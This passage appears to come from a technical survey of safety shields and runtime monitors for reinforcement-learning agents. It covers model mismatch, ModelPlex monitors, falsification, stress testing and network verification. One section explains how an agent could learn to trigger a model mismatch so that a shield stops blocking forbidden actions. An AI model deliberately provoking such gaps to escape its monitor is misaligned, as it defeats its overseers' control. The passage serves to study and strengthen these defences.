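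The guarantee also requires that every external effect available to the agent pass through the verified boundary. If the agent can reach the network some other way, the symbols won't record what it does there, so the paper recommends isolating the agent as well. It also describes how a specification can pass verification and three further automatic checks while nothing monitors safety at run time. This can happen because the checks don't test whether each part of the safety rule restricts anything, and a condition that can never apply is trivially satisfied.

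*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations of natural-language rules into formal logic are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A verifier may then prove, correctly, that the agent obeys a rule nobody intended. The survey also finds that monitors that check an agent as it runs offer guarantees for only one or a few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks. For instance, an agent might cancel a customer's booking and then be blocked from making a replacement booking that breaks the price rule. The customer would be left without a booking, even though every action the agent completed was allowed.

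## Detecting model errors during operation and correcting them

A monitor watches a run and reports when a stated condition fails. The simplest monitor for a safety rule reads the labels at each step and raises an alarm when the rule's automaton reaches "violated". For the water tank, it raises the alarm only after the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, reject this design because the alarm comes too late to act on. They also reject a monitor that waits for the state to leave the region in which the controller is provably safe, because the controller may then be unable to prevent a violation.

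A third kind of monitor compares each observed transition with the abstract model and raises an alarm when the system moves from cell C to cell C′ under action a but the model has no transition C →ᵃ C′. Suppose someone fits a wider pipe to the water tank, so that an open valve lets in 3 litres a second instead of the 2 that the model allows. Nobody draws any water, and the agent, which gets more reward when the tank is full, opens the valve when the tank holds 61 litres and keeps it open as long as the shield permits.

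| What the monitor compares | Time of the first alarm | Level at that time |
|---|---|---|
| Labels with the rule | 13 seconds | 100 litres |
| Current state with the winning region | 13 seconds | 100 litres |
| Transition with the abstract model | 1 second | 64 litres |

The winning region gives no advance warning here. At 97 litres the state is still inside it, because the model predicts at most 99 litres one second later. The transition monitor gives twelve seconds' warning, and would have given two steps' warning for the cart that moved faster than its model predicted.

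If the agent has taken only allowed actions and the transition monitor has raised no alarm, the run so far has been safe. The inductive proof that a shield is sound uses only the transitions that occur, so the model doesn't have to be right about any others. This is useful when a reward leads the agent to untested states, because the monitor checks the model in those states.

Even with a monitor, the next transition can be the first one missing from the model, and it can do harm immediately. If a drone's rotor fails beside a building, the alarm and the collision may come in the same step. The monitor also depends on the sensors that supply the abstract states, and it can't detect a harm that has no label.

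### What the shield guarantees after a mismatch

The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues already contains the information that such an alarm needs, because it represents the abstract model as a second automaton, which enters an error state when an observation contradicts the model. The game counts a product state as safe for the agent if

the rule's automaton is in a safe state, or the model's automaton is in its error state

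The second half of the condition produces the paradise state, in which the shield blocks nothing. Without that half, the environment could win the game from any state by doing something the model excludes, and no shield would exist. Alshiekh and colleagues note that observing such behaviour proves the abstraction incorrect, but their construction doesn't raise an alarm when this happens.

In the tank with the wider pipe, the shield enters the paradise state at 64 litres and stays there. From then on, it lets the agent open the valve at 98 litres. It also stops enforcing the rule that the valve must hold each setting for three seconds, although that rule does not depend on the pipe's width. The correctness theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that no violation occurs before the first mismatch.

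By contrast, a shield that looks up the current cell in a table keeps working after a mismatch, so it would still close the valve at 98 litres. This is an advantage after a single disturbance, because if the system lands in the winning region and then behaves as modelled, the induction starts again from there. With the wider pipe, however, the mismatch recurs every second, and the table still lets the agent overflow the tank from 97 litres.

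The paradise state may also affect what the agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues require the agent to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, so during training it could discover that the shield allows every action after a mismatch. If the agent can cause a mismatch, perhaps by driving fast, and normally forbidden actions earn more reward, it has an incentive to cause one. This follows from the construction, though their experiments don't test for it.

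A deployed shield therefore needs an alarm and a fallback action, such as closing the valve or stopping the vehicle. The designer can't rely on the refuted model to show that the fallback is safe, and sometimes no fallback satisfies the whole rule. If the agent opens the valve at 93 litres and the level rises to 96 in one second, keeping the valve open for the two remaining compulsory seconds could raise it to 102 and cause an overflow. Closing the valve at once prevents the overflow but breaks the three-second requirement. The designer has to decide in advance which part of the rule matters more.

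### ModelPlex monitors

Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex automatically derives monitors from a safety proof. The system's designer first writes a model that combines the controller's choices with differential equations for the physics, and proves before deployment that every run of it is safe. ModelPlex then turns the model into an arithmetic formula that a computer can check quickly during operation.

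Their example is a simpler water tank with capacity m, in which the controller directly chooses the net flow f, between −1 and 1 litre per second. At most ε seconds pass between decisions. The controller may choose any flow that can't overfill the tank before the next decision, so f must be at most (m − x)/ε, where x is the present level. Write x⁺ for the next measured level, f⁺ for the flow the controller chose and t⁺ for the time since its decision. The monitor checks that

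- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
- x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The first line concerns the controller, the second the physics, and the third the conditions under which the equations apply. ModelPlex produces the formula and a proof that any pair of measurements satisfying it is a possible step of the model. By Theorem 1 of Mitsch and Platzer, the latest measured state is safe if the run starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check.

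That theorem assumes that every variable outside the model stays constant. Mitsch and Platzer remove this assumption in a corollary, which allows the temperature of the water, for example, to change freely. The monitor must cover every variable that the model changes, and every variable on which the model, the safety condition or the monitor itself depends. The theorem would then still hold if an agent's reward depended on temperature and the agent varied the temperature freely.

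ModelPlex can produce three monitors, which act at different moments.

| Monitor | When it acts | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before an action takes effect | The verified controller could have chosen this action | A verified action replaces it |
| Prediction monitor | Before an action takes effect | The system will stay safe until the next check, even if it deviates from the model by a stated amount | The fail-safe controller takes over |
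| Model monitor | After the system has moved | The model can explain the movement | The system starts a fail-safe action |

A controller monitor on its own is essentially a shield. The prediction monitor is needed because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, decisions come every second, and the true flow may differ from the chosen one by up to 0.3 litres per second. At 99.5 litres, the controller monitor accepts a flow of 0.5 litres per second, but the prediction monitor accepts at most 0.2. At 99.9 litres, the prediction monitor requires the controller to drain the tank at 0.2 litres per second or faster. This margin keeps the tank from overflowing during one deviation of the expected size, so the system can still react.

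The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if the real system can deviate from the model without limit. In that case, their monitors still detect deviations at each measurement, but the fail-safe action is only a best effort.

If the equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ had to hold exactly, a sensor error of a hundredth of a litre would also raise an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer therefore recommend including ordinary sensor errors and disturbances in the model, so that only larger deviations raise an alarm. The safety proof must then cover those errors, which leaves the controller fewer permitted actions.

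### Letting the agent improvise

A verified fallback action isn't always the best response to a situation that the model doesn't describe. On ice, for instance, braking as hard as possible may not stop a car soonest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) proposes justified speculative control. At each step, the model monitor checks whether the last transition fits the model. If it does, the learning agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor accepts. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action.

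Every state the agent visits is provably safe if the model is accurate. After a mismatch the method provides no guarantee, but its restrictions return as soon as a transition fits the model again, whereas the paradise state removes them permanently. By then the system may be in a state from which the verified controller can no longer avoid a violation.

Fulton and Platzer experimented with a simple version of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. In a second experiment, the simulator had a 5% chance of moving the cars two units closer together, a change the model doesn't allow for. They trained the agents for 100,000 steps, then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states.

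| Environment and method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled, speculative control | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled, ordinary Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Disturbed, speculative control | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Disturbed, ordinary Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The ordinary agent crashed from more than 80% of the starting states even in the accurately modelled environment, so it is a weak baseline. The shielded agent was safe but lost the car in front 96% of the time. The disturbances were also random and did not depend on the agent's actions. The experiment therefore indicates how the method handles occasional random disturbances, but not what happens when a reward leads the agent to the states in which the model fails.

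In a variant, Fulton and Platzer replaced the agent's usual reward after a mismatch, so that it minimised the distance to the nearest behaviour consistent with the model. With disturbances at 5%, 25% and 50% of steps, crashes fell from 3 to 2, from 18 to 16 and from 41 to 34. These differences are small, and they call the results preliminary. But the idea addresses a weakness in speculative control. Once the shield stops restricting the agent, the agent is careful only if its reward gives it a reason to be, and many shielded agents have no penalty for crashing. The replacement reward gives the agent a reason to be careful during that period.

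### Keeping several models at once

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts from a set of candidate models instead of one, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The algorithm removes a candidate whenever a transition contradicts it, and the agent may take only actions that are safe in every remaining candidate.

For example, a car's brakes should slow it by 5 metres per second every second, but the true figure could be 100%, 75% or 50% of that. At 20 m/s the car would need 40, 53 or 80 metres to stop, so at first it must keep 80 metres clear. One second of braking then reduces its speed by 5, 3.75 or 2.5 m/s. If the reduction is 3.75 m/s, the algorithm discards the 100% and 50% models, and from then on the car needs only the stopping distance calculated for the 75% model.

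Their safety theorem assumes that the initial set contains an accurate model and that some action is always safe in all the remaining candidates. The accurate model never contradicts an observation, so it stays in the set, and every action the agent takes is safe according to it. The agent can use any reward to choose among these actions. In another version of the algorithm, the agent favours actions that distinguish between the candidates. The set then almost surely shrinks to the accurate model, provided that in every state, for each wrong candidate, some safe action would show that it is wrong.

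If none of the candidate models is accurate, the outcome can be much worse. Suppose the brakes work at only 40%. The first second of braking slows the car by 2 m/s, which contradicts all three models. The published algorithm makes an action available if it is allowed under every remaining model, so when no models remain, every action is available. The car then has no restrictions, even though it needs 100 metres to stop. A rule that triggers a fallback when no models remain would be simple to add, but the theorem doesn't cover the fallback.

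Discarding models permanently also assumes that conditions stay the same. In the cruise-control experiment, Fulton and Platzer drew a random error in the car's acceleration for each of 1,000 training episodes and kept it constant within the episode. The new algorithm had no crashes, compared with 204 for speculative control, and collected more reward. If the brakes had deteriorated mid-episode, the algorithm might already have discarded the model that had just become accurate. In another experiment, where a car crosses a junction and then meets a pedestrian, they restored the full set of models between the two tasks.

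### When no single observation is decisive

A probabilistic model gives most bad events a small but positive probability. If the model predicts that the robot slips on a bend 0.3% of the time, one slip there does not show that the model is wrong. A monitor has to count events, and it should keep testing the model as they arrive, because waiting for a fixed number of trips would delay the alarm.

A standard method is the cumulative sum test. Suppose the shield allows the bend because it estimates the chance of a slip at no more than 1%, and the designer wants to detect a rise to about 10%. The monitor keeps a score M, which starts at 1. After each trip round the bend, it updates the score as follows:

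M ← max(1, M) × 0.10/0.01 = max(1, M) × 10 if the robot slipped

M ← max(1, M) × 0.90/0.99 ≈ max(1, M) × 0.909 if it did not

The multiplier is the probability of the outcome at a 10% risk divided by its probability at a 1% risk. The maximum prevents a long quiet period from driving M so low that later slips can't raise it in time. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 10,000. If the chance of a slip on each trip is at most 1%, whatever has happened before, the expected multiplier is never above 1, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 trips under any policy.

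When the bonus for deliveries in the rain raised the robot's average slip rate to about 18%, this test would have raised an alarm after about 29 trips on average, about five of which would have ended in a slip. If the rate rose only to 2%, twice the limit, the score would tend to fall, and the test might miss the change for a very long time. A version designed to detect a 2% rate would take more than 2,000 trips and 40 slips on average to do so.

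If every counted event is a collision, five collisions must happen before the alarm is raised. It is better to count a frequent, harmless event with the same cause, such as brief wheelspin on wet ground. A designer monitoring hundreds of states and actions also needs a higher threshold for each test, or false alarms will be common.

The test measures an average over trips. If 4% of the robot's trips are on wet ground, its average risk is about 0.9%, and the score stays low even though the risk on each wet trip is 20%. That may be acceptable if the operator cares only about the total number of slips, but that total depends on the share of wet trips, which the next change in the reward could alter.

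### Testing whether history helps prediction

An omitted variable can be detectable in the data before the reward changes. In a Markov decision process, the current state and action contain everything that helps predict the next state. If earlier abstract history also helps predict the next abstract state, the current abstract state is missing relevant information.

Suppose the ground is wet on 1% of days and stays wet all day. Over all trips, the robot slips on 0.3% of them. But if it has just slipped, the ground is probably wet, with a probability of

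(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 67%

and the chance of a slip on the next trip that day is about 13%, some 45 times the average. In a record of 10,000 trips, about 30 would end in a slip. If history made no difference, the 30 trips that came next would contain 0.09 slips on average, and the chance of seeing three or more would be about one in 10,000. With wet and dry days, the expected number is four.

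This could reveal the problem with the abstraction while the robot still follows its old policy. A frequency test can't do that, because the estimated average of 0.3% is still correct then.

Comparing two groups of trips is enough when there are few abstract states. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi et al., 2020) presents a more general test that doesn't assume a particular form for the distribution of the data. A designer can apply such a test repeatedly, adding one more past step to the state each time, until further history no longer helps predict what happens next.

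The extra steps can sometimes repair the abstraction without a new sensor. If the cart on the short track has just moved from cell 3 to cell 6, its speed is 3, so a state that includes the last two cells contains the missing variable. Similarly, a bouncing ball's previous height helps show whether it is rising or falling.

A positive result matters when the shield uses probabilities, or when history points to a move that the model lacks. In the tank that drains at half a litre per second, the abstract level falls every other second, so history helps to predict it, yet the shield is safe. A model that lists only which moves are possible assigns them no probabilities that the test could refute.

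A negative result does not rule out an omitted variable. If each trip's load were heavy or light at random, independently of the last, a slip on one trip would not help predict a slip on the next. The abstract history would pass the test, but an agent that could see the load might still choose to take the bend only when the load was heavy. A variable that affects only the reward, such as a parcel's colour, does not affect the abstract movements, so the test does not need to detect it. The test can therefore separate some dangerous omissions from harmless ones, but only when the dangerous variable persists long enough to affect several observations.

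### Removing false transitions and adding missing ones

Extra transitions in the abstract model make a shield too cautious, and missing ones make it unsafe, so the two errors need opposite repairs.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is a standard way to correct an abstract model that allows runs the concrete system cannot produce. A verifier searches the abstract model for a run that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it checks whether the concrete system could follow the same run. If it could, the concrete system can break the rule too. Otherwise, the method finds the step at which the concrete system can no longer follow the run and splits the abstract state responsible.

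For the tank that drains at half a litre per second, splitting each one-litre cell into two half-litre cells removes the impossible run in which the level drops by a whole litre every second. The level now drops by exactly one cell each second, so the shield can let the valve stay closed for longer.

This method can't find a missing transition. It starts from abstract runs that break the rule, and the model of the tank with the wider pipe contains no such run under the shield. The verifier would therefore report that the shield is safe, and refinement would never begin. Refinement also only removes behaviour from the model, so it couldn't add the missing transition.

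The designer also has to decide how far to generalise from the observation. The monitor recorded the level rising from 61 to 64 litres. If the designer adds only that transition, the shield will still allow the valve to open at 93 litres. If an open valve can let in 3 litres per second at any level, the designer has to add the faster rise to every cell and repeat the backward search. The highest safe level for opening the valve is then 90 litres, because the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can raise the level to 99. The observation alone does not justify this larger correction; the designer also needs some knowledge of how pipes behave.

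The new shield protects the tank only if the current state lies in the new winning region. A tank at 93 litres whose valve has just opened is outside that region, so it is best to correct the model soon after the first mismatch, at 64 litres. The agent should also retrain under the new shield. The new policy may visit different states, so the monitor has to keep running.

When a model is corrected, its safety proof needs updating too. Fulton and Platzer define a verification-preserving model update as a change that alters the model and its proof together, so that the new model is also provably safe. Their library can add a disturbance to the equations of motion or turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle, and it adjusts the controller and the proof to match. They recommend making most such updates at design time because computing them takes a lot of computation, so someone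 has to predict how the model is likely to fail.

### Shields that become less cautious as they learn

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, avoid repeating the proof during operation by proving safety for a whole family of models in advance. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point e on the track. The driver commands an acceleration u, but the actual acceleration is θu + φ, and neither θ nor φ is known. The shield works with a lower bound on θ, written θ_low, and an upper bound on φ, written φ_high. If full braking is a command of −B, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least

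b = θ_low · B − φ_high

and the shield keeps its position x and speed v within

x + v²/(2b) ≤ e

The proof covers every combination of bounds for which b is positive, as long as the bounds are true. During operation, the system measures the actual acceleration and uses the measurements to tighten the bounds. With B = 1 m/s² and starting bounds of 0.6 for θ and 0.1 for φ, b is 0.5 m/s², so a train travelling at 40 m/s needs 1,600 metres to stop. If the bounds tighten to 0.9 and 0.05, the stopping distance falls to about 940 metres.

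Feng and colleagues require that tighter bounds only enlarge the set of states that count as safe, so learning can't make a safe state unsafe. Each formula that computes a new bound from measurements requires a separate proof of soundness. The agent can choose, or even learn to choose, which formula to use and when, and so manages its own allowance for statistical error. Because every formula is sound, a poor choice slows the train but doesn't reduce the probability of safety below the stated level.

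They also treat quantities that vary from place to place. If the track has an unknown slope, its effect on the train at position x is an unknown function f(x). The designer assumes a limit k on how quickly f can change per metre. If f was at most c at position y, then

f(x) ≤ c + k · |x − y|

so a measurement gives a tight bound nearby and a looser one further along. The shield uses this bound where it is better than the worst case for the whole line.

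These shields adapt only within the assumptions of the proof. The train must respond to commands according to the stated formula, the measurement noise must have the stated distribution, and the slope must not change faster than k allows. θ and φ are fixed in this model. If the brakes wear out, θ falls, and a bound learned from last year's measurements may no longer be true, which would make the shield too permissive. An operator could discard old measurements after a certain time, or run a separate monitor to check whether new measurements agree with the current bounds.

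### Shields for rules that change during a run

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025), Corsi, Mallik and colleagues keep the model of the system's movement fixed and adapt to changes in the safety rule. They consider a robot that explores unknown territory and detects obstacles only at close range. Each new obstacle adds a set of positions the robot must avoid.

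Computing a shield for every possible combination of obstacles would take too long. With 20 possible obstacles there are more than a million combinations. Instead, the designer computes one shield for each obstacle in advance. When the robot detects several obstacles, the software combines their shields in two steps:

1. In each state, it keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow.
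2. It removes any state in which no action is left, then any action that could lead to such a state, and repeats this until nothing changes.

The second step is necessary because two shields can each be correct and still conflict. The robot may have to turn left to avoid one obstacle and right to avoid the other. It must then avoid reaching that position, although neither shield forbids it. Corsi and colleagues prove that the resulting shield allows every action that is safe under the combined rule in the abstract model. Because the abstract model meets the covering condition, the guarantee carries over to the concrete robot.

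A new obstacle can also appear when the robot is already moving too fast to stop, leaving the shield for the updated rule with no safe action. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the robot's view as unsafe, so the robot must always be able to stay within the area it can currently see. The robot keeps using its present shield until the software finds a new one that accepts its current state. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then never runs out of safe actions. A robot rewarded for speed will still approach the edge of its view as fast as the shield allows, but it will be able to stop there.

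In their experiments, the advance computation finished within minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time. No run was unsafe, which they describe as unsurprising because the shields are correct by construction.

The guarantee holds only if the obstacles don't move, the designer's list includes every obstacle the robot might find, and the model of the robot's movement is correct, including its limit on outside disturbances. The software updates where the robot may go, but not the original figures for how quickly it can stop. If the floor is more slippery than the designer assumed, every precomputed shield contains the same error, and so does any combination of them.

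## Searching for violations before deployment

A monitor detects an error in the abstract model only once the deployed system encounters it. Testers can look for such errors earlier, in a simulator, where a collision harms nobody. The simulator has to include the variables that the abstraction omits. Searching the abstract model would find no violations, because a shield for absolute safety already blocks every action that could lead to one there.

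### What clean runs prove

Suppose testers run a shielded agent N times, with independent starting states and disturbances, and see no violations. If each run has a probability p of a violation, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 99% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 1%:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/N) ≈ 4.6/N

The upper bound on the probability of a violation is about 4.5% after 100 clean runs and about 0.0005% after a million. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested their sampled shields this way. For cruise control, the voltage converter and the oil pump, they report that the probability of safety is at least 99.9995%, which agrees with the formula for a million clean runs. Their figure for the bouncing ball is 99.9999%, which would take about 4.6 million clean runs.

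The bound applies only to the agent and the conditions in the test. Suppose a shield's model is wrong only in a state that a vehicle reaches by accelerating 30 times in a row. A test agent that picks at random between two actions reaches that state about once in a billion runs, so a million runs will almost certainly contain no violations, even though an agent rewarded for speed might reach it every time.

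Repeated testing also weakens the result. If a designer keeps altering a faulty shield, and every version has a violation rate just above the bound, there is an even chance that at least one of the first 70 versions passes.

### Choosing the test agent

Brorholt and colleagues used a random agent because they expected a trained one to challenge the shield less. But a trained agent could instead concentrate on the few states where the shield is wrong. Heck and colleagues' experiments support both possibilities, since which agent was riskier depended on the task.

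Testing with random behaviour can miss many violations. In one experiment in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019), a pursuer tried to catch the system under test within a time limit. A trained pursuer succeeded from 68% of the starting positions, and random ones from about 10%. These figures give an idea of how much more often a trained opponent can make a system fail, but they don't measure how often trained agents find a shield's errors, because the pursuer was part of the environment and had no shield.

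A reward can also change which situations a shield has to handle. In one *Snake* experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the reward encouraged agents to cut off the opposing snake. The agents trained with a shield mostly tried to do this and neglected the apples. Random play would probably bring the snakes close together far less often.

It therefore seems best to test with three agents: a random one, one trained on the intended reward, and one rewarded for violations. All three must act through the shield. The agent trained on the intended reward gives the most relevant violation rate, but the designer must repeat the test whenever that reward changes. The agent rewarded for violations ignores delivery fees and bonuses, so any violation it finds remains possible under every future reward.

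The shield may still be unsafe even if the violation-seeking agent finds no violations. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (2021) describes tests in which a car ahead learned to cause collisions. The researchers trained three of these adversaries against each driving model, and considered two models safe because they kept their distance. That conclusion is too strong, since a fourth adversary or longer training might have succeeded. Ordinary driving also needs its own tests. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that an autopilot that passes a critical test may still fail a less critical one.

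### Falsification

An agent rewarded only for violations learns nothing until it causes one. Falsification avoids this problem by measuring how close each run came to a violation. For a shielded agent, it could work as follows:

1. Choose a margin that is positive when a run is safe and negative when it breaks the rule.
2. Decide what the search may vary. This should include the starting state, disturbances such as gusts and sensor errors, and the agent's choices among the allowed actions.
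3. Simulate a run, record its smallest margin, and use the results so far to choose the next run.
4. When the margin falls below zero, replay the run with the same start, disturbances and actions. Check that the violation recurs, and find the first transition that the abstract model lacks.

The margin should use concrete variables. If it is the distance to the wall, a cart in cell 6 of the ten-cell track has a margin of 4 whether its speed is 1 or 3. If it is 9 minus the cell where the cart would stop under full braking, the margin is 3 at speed 1 and 0 at speed 3. The second margin steers the search towards fast carts, but computing it requires the speed, which the faulty abstraction left out.

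Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the method with a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The margin is

120 − (highest speed in the first 20 seconds)

The search chooses seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for only the first three settings, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, about 0.4 below the limit. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the rule.

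In the proposed search, a language model reads the names of the inputs and the results of earlier runs, then suggests the next run. The table compares this search with random sampling and with FReaK, which fits a simpler model to the system and searches that model. It lists how many of ten searches succeeded and the average number of simulations each success took.

| System | Random sampling | FReaK | Language model |
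|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a speed limit | 0 | 10 (4.8 simulations) | 10 (1.0) |
| Aircraft avoiding the ground | 0 | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| Neural-network controller | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| Steam condenser | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

Each random search could use up to 1,500 simulations. If all ten used their full allowance on the car, they made 15,000 runs without a violation, which gives a 99% upper bound of 0.03% on the violation rate. But the car breaks the limit whenever the driver holds the throttle fully open, which is the first thing an agent rewarded for speed would learn to do. The bound doesn't apply to that agent because it assumes random throttle settings.

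A guided search can also miss violations. The language model found none for four of the 21 specifications, although every FReaK search on those four found one. The language model was limited to 100 simulations per search and might have found some of these violations with more. Using several search methods is therefore safer than relying on one.

The simulator limits what any of these searches can find. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a simulator may reproduce average behaviour well but extreme behaviour badly, and recommends checking the extremes before making a safety claim. Some methods, such as the one in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), search a learned substitute for the system. A violation in a substitute may be an artefact, so testers should replay it on the original simulator or, if it is safe, on the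 real system.

### Finding the likeliest failure

Falsification may find a crash that occurs only under an implausible series of gusts. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al.) therefore distinguishes falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure.

Adaptive stress testing finds likely failures. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype system for preventing mid-air collisions. A solver controls the environment and learns by reinforcement learning which disturbances make the system fail. Let E be the set of failure states and let a₀, …, aₜ be the disturbances. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

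maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

For example, suppose a drone crashes if it meets either one violent gust, with a probability of 0.01%, or three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The three moderate gusts have a combined probability of 0.1%, so the solver should prefer them. The method needs no information about the tested system's internals, which makes it practical for large systems. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes its use for ships' control systems.

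The method usually keeps the tested system's policy fixed. To test a shield, the solver would also have to choose the agent's actions, and testers should leave the probabilities of those actions out of the calculation. Otherwise the search would rank the delivery robot's slips on wet bends as unlikely, because the old policy rarely took the bend in the rain. A new bonus can make the agent certain to take any allowed action, but it has no effect on how often it rains.

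Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the solver in adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no policy could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a wider range of failures. Unavoidable failures have some use in testing a shield, because they may reveal states that the shield should never have let the agent enter.

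### Combining a model checker with a search

*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) compares a symbolic check of trained agents with a search for violations that the check missed. The method groups recorded states into clusters and builds a model by estimating how often the agent moves from one cluster to another. A learned risk critic predicts the future safety cost from each cluster and labels the cluster safe or unsafe. Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, then checks whether the probability that the agent reaches its goal without entering an unsafe cluster meets a required minimum.

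The search starts from the states with the highest predicted risk. Five neural networks estimate how familiar each state is, and their disagreement indicates a lack of data. If a state is too familiar, the method alters it in the direction where the agent's value estimates fit worst. It records a violation when the critic's predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

| Task | Violations found by the search | With a safety shield added |
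|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 94 | 63 |
| *Navigation2* | 86 | 57 |

Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task before Le and colleagues added the shield, and none in either of the two tasks afterwards. The shield switches to a cautious policy when the critic predicts too much risk, so it has no soundness proof. An abstract check can find no violations even when many are predicted.

Storm's results also depended on the choice of abstraction. When Le and colleagues grouped the same agents' states with a standard clustering method, Storm found two violations in *Navigation2* and none in the other tasks. The standard clusters matched the agents' choices less often.

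They state that finding no violation does not establish that a policy is safe. Their theorem limits the chance of missing one, but it assumes that every unsafe run either appears in the abstract model or starts in a state already marked as high-risk. That assumption may be false if the abstraction omits a dangerous variable. The counts also need caution because they are the critic's predictions, some of them for altered states that the agent may never reach, and the shield relies on the same critic. Replaying the runs and counting actual collisions would give stronger evidence.

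### Verifying the trained network

A network verifier checks every input in a set, whereas tests only sample an agent's behaviour. Given a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of unsafe outputs Y, the verifier searches for an x in X such that f(x) is in Y. For example, X might contain all the sensor readings a robot could receive when an obstacle is directly ahead, and Y the outputs that make it drive forward. Because X is defined over the network's own inputs, the check can include variables that a shield's abstraction omits.

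In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task and examined the best five. None collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. The researchers later measured collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62% for agents running without a shield. If these are rates per trial, five such agents would all complete 100 trials without a collision about one time in six.

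One method uses verification to decide when a shield has to run. It divides the network's inputs into regions, proves that the network acts safely in some of them, and activates the shield in the rest. Verifying one navigation agent took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours, and the shield was then active for 29% to 45% of the agent's decisions. Running the shield less often saves computing time, but the safety proof depends on the network. If a new reward changes the network, the designer has to verify it again or run the shield everywhere, whereas a sound shield that is always active needs no new proof.

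An input marked as unsafe may be one the agent cannot reach. A network can also pass every check of a single decision and still cause an accident over many steps. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes methods that analyse the network and its environment together over time. These methods need a model of how the environment changes, so a transition missing from the model can make the proof wrong, as it can for a shield.

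Computing time is another obstacle. For one aircraft-collision network in the survey, finding the entire set of unsafe inputs took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found about 90% of the set in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Marzari and colleagues say the unsolved problems include inaccurate environment models, rare events over long runs, networks with memory, and transformers.

A more recent method, *VESPA* (2026), fine-tunes a symbolic policy, such as a decision tree, until it can prove that the policy is safe, so no shield has to correct the policy's actions after deployment. However, proving safety takes more work as the number of state variables and the size of the policy grow, and the proof covers only that policy.

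### Measurements from outside the abstraction

A robot that knocks over an unlabelled vase can pass all these tests. A run counts as clean if it contains no labelled violations, the falsifier computes its margin from the safety rule, and the network verifier checks only the outputs listed as unsafe. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that falsification requires specifications written by hand. To find other harms, testers need a measurement that the abstraction doesn't supply.

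Testers can log extra variables. A vibration sensor could register knocks, and a second camera with a clean lens could reveal that the first had mistaken a red light for green. The extra sensor should not share the weaknesses of the one the shield uses, because two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen may make the same mistake.

Human reviewers can notice harms that nobody thought to log. If they watch 460 randomly chosen runs and see no harm, the 99% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful runs is 1%, provided they never miss one. If they notice only half the harmful runs, the bound doubles to 2%. Reviewers could also watch the runs with the highest reward, where harmful shortcuts seem most likely, but finding no harm in those runs would give no bound for the others.

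Testers can also compare the new agent with an older policy whose side effects people already accept. They run both from the same starting states with the same disturbances, then look for differences in every logged variable. If the average distance from furniture falls from 80 centimetres to 10, somebody should watch the recordings, even if neither policy has broken anything yet. With 200 unrelated variables and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, about two will appear to have changed by chance. Lee describes a version of adaptive stress testing that searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. Testers could use it to find conditions in which only the new agent causes harm.

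### A check for reward terms

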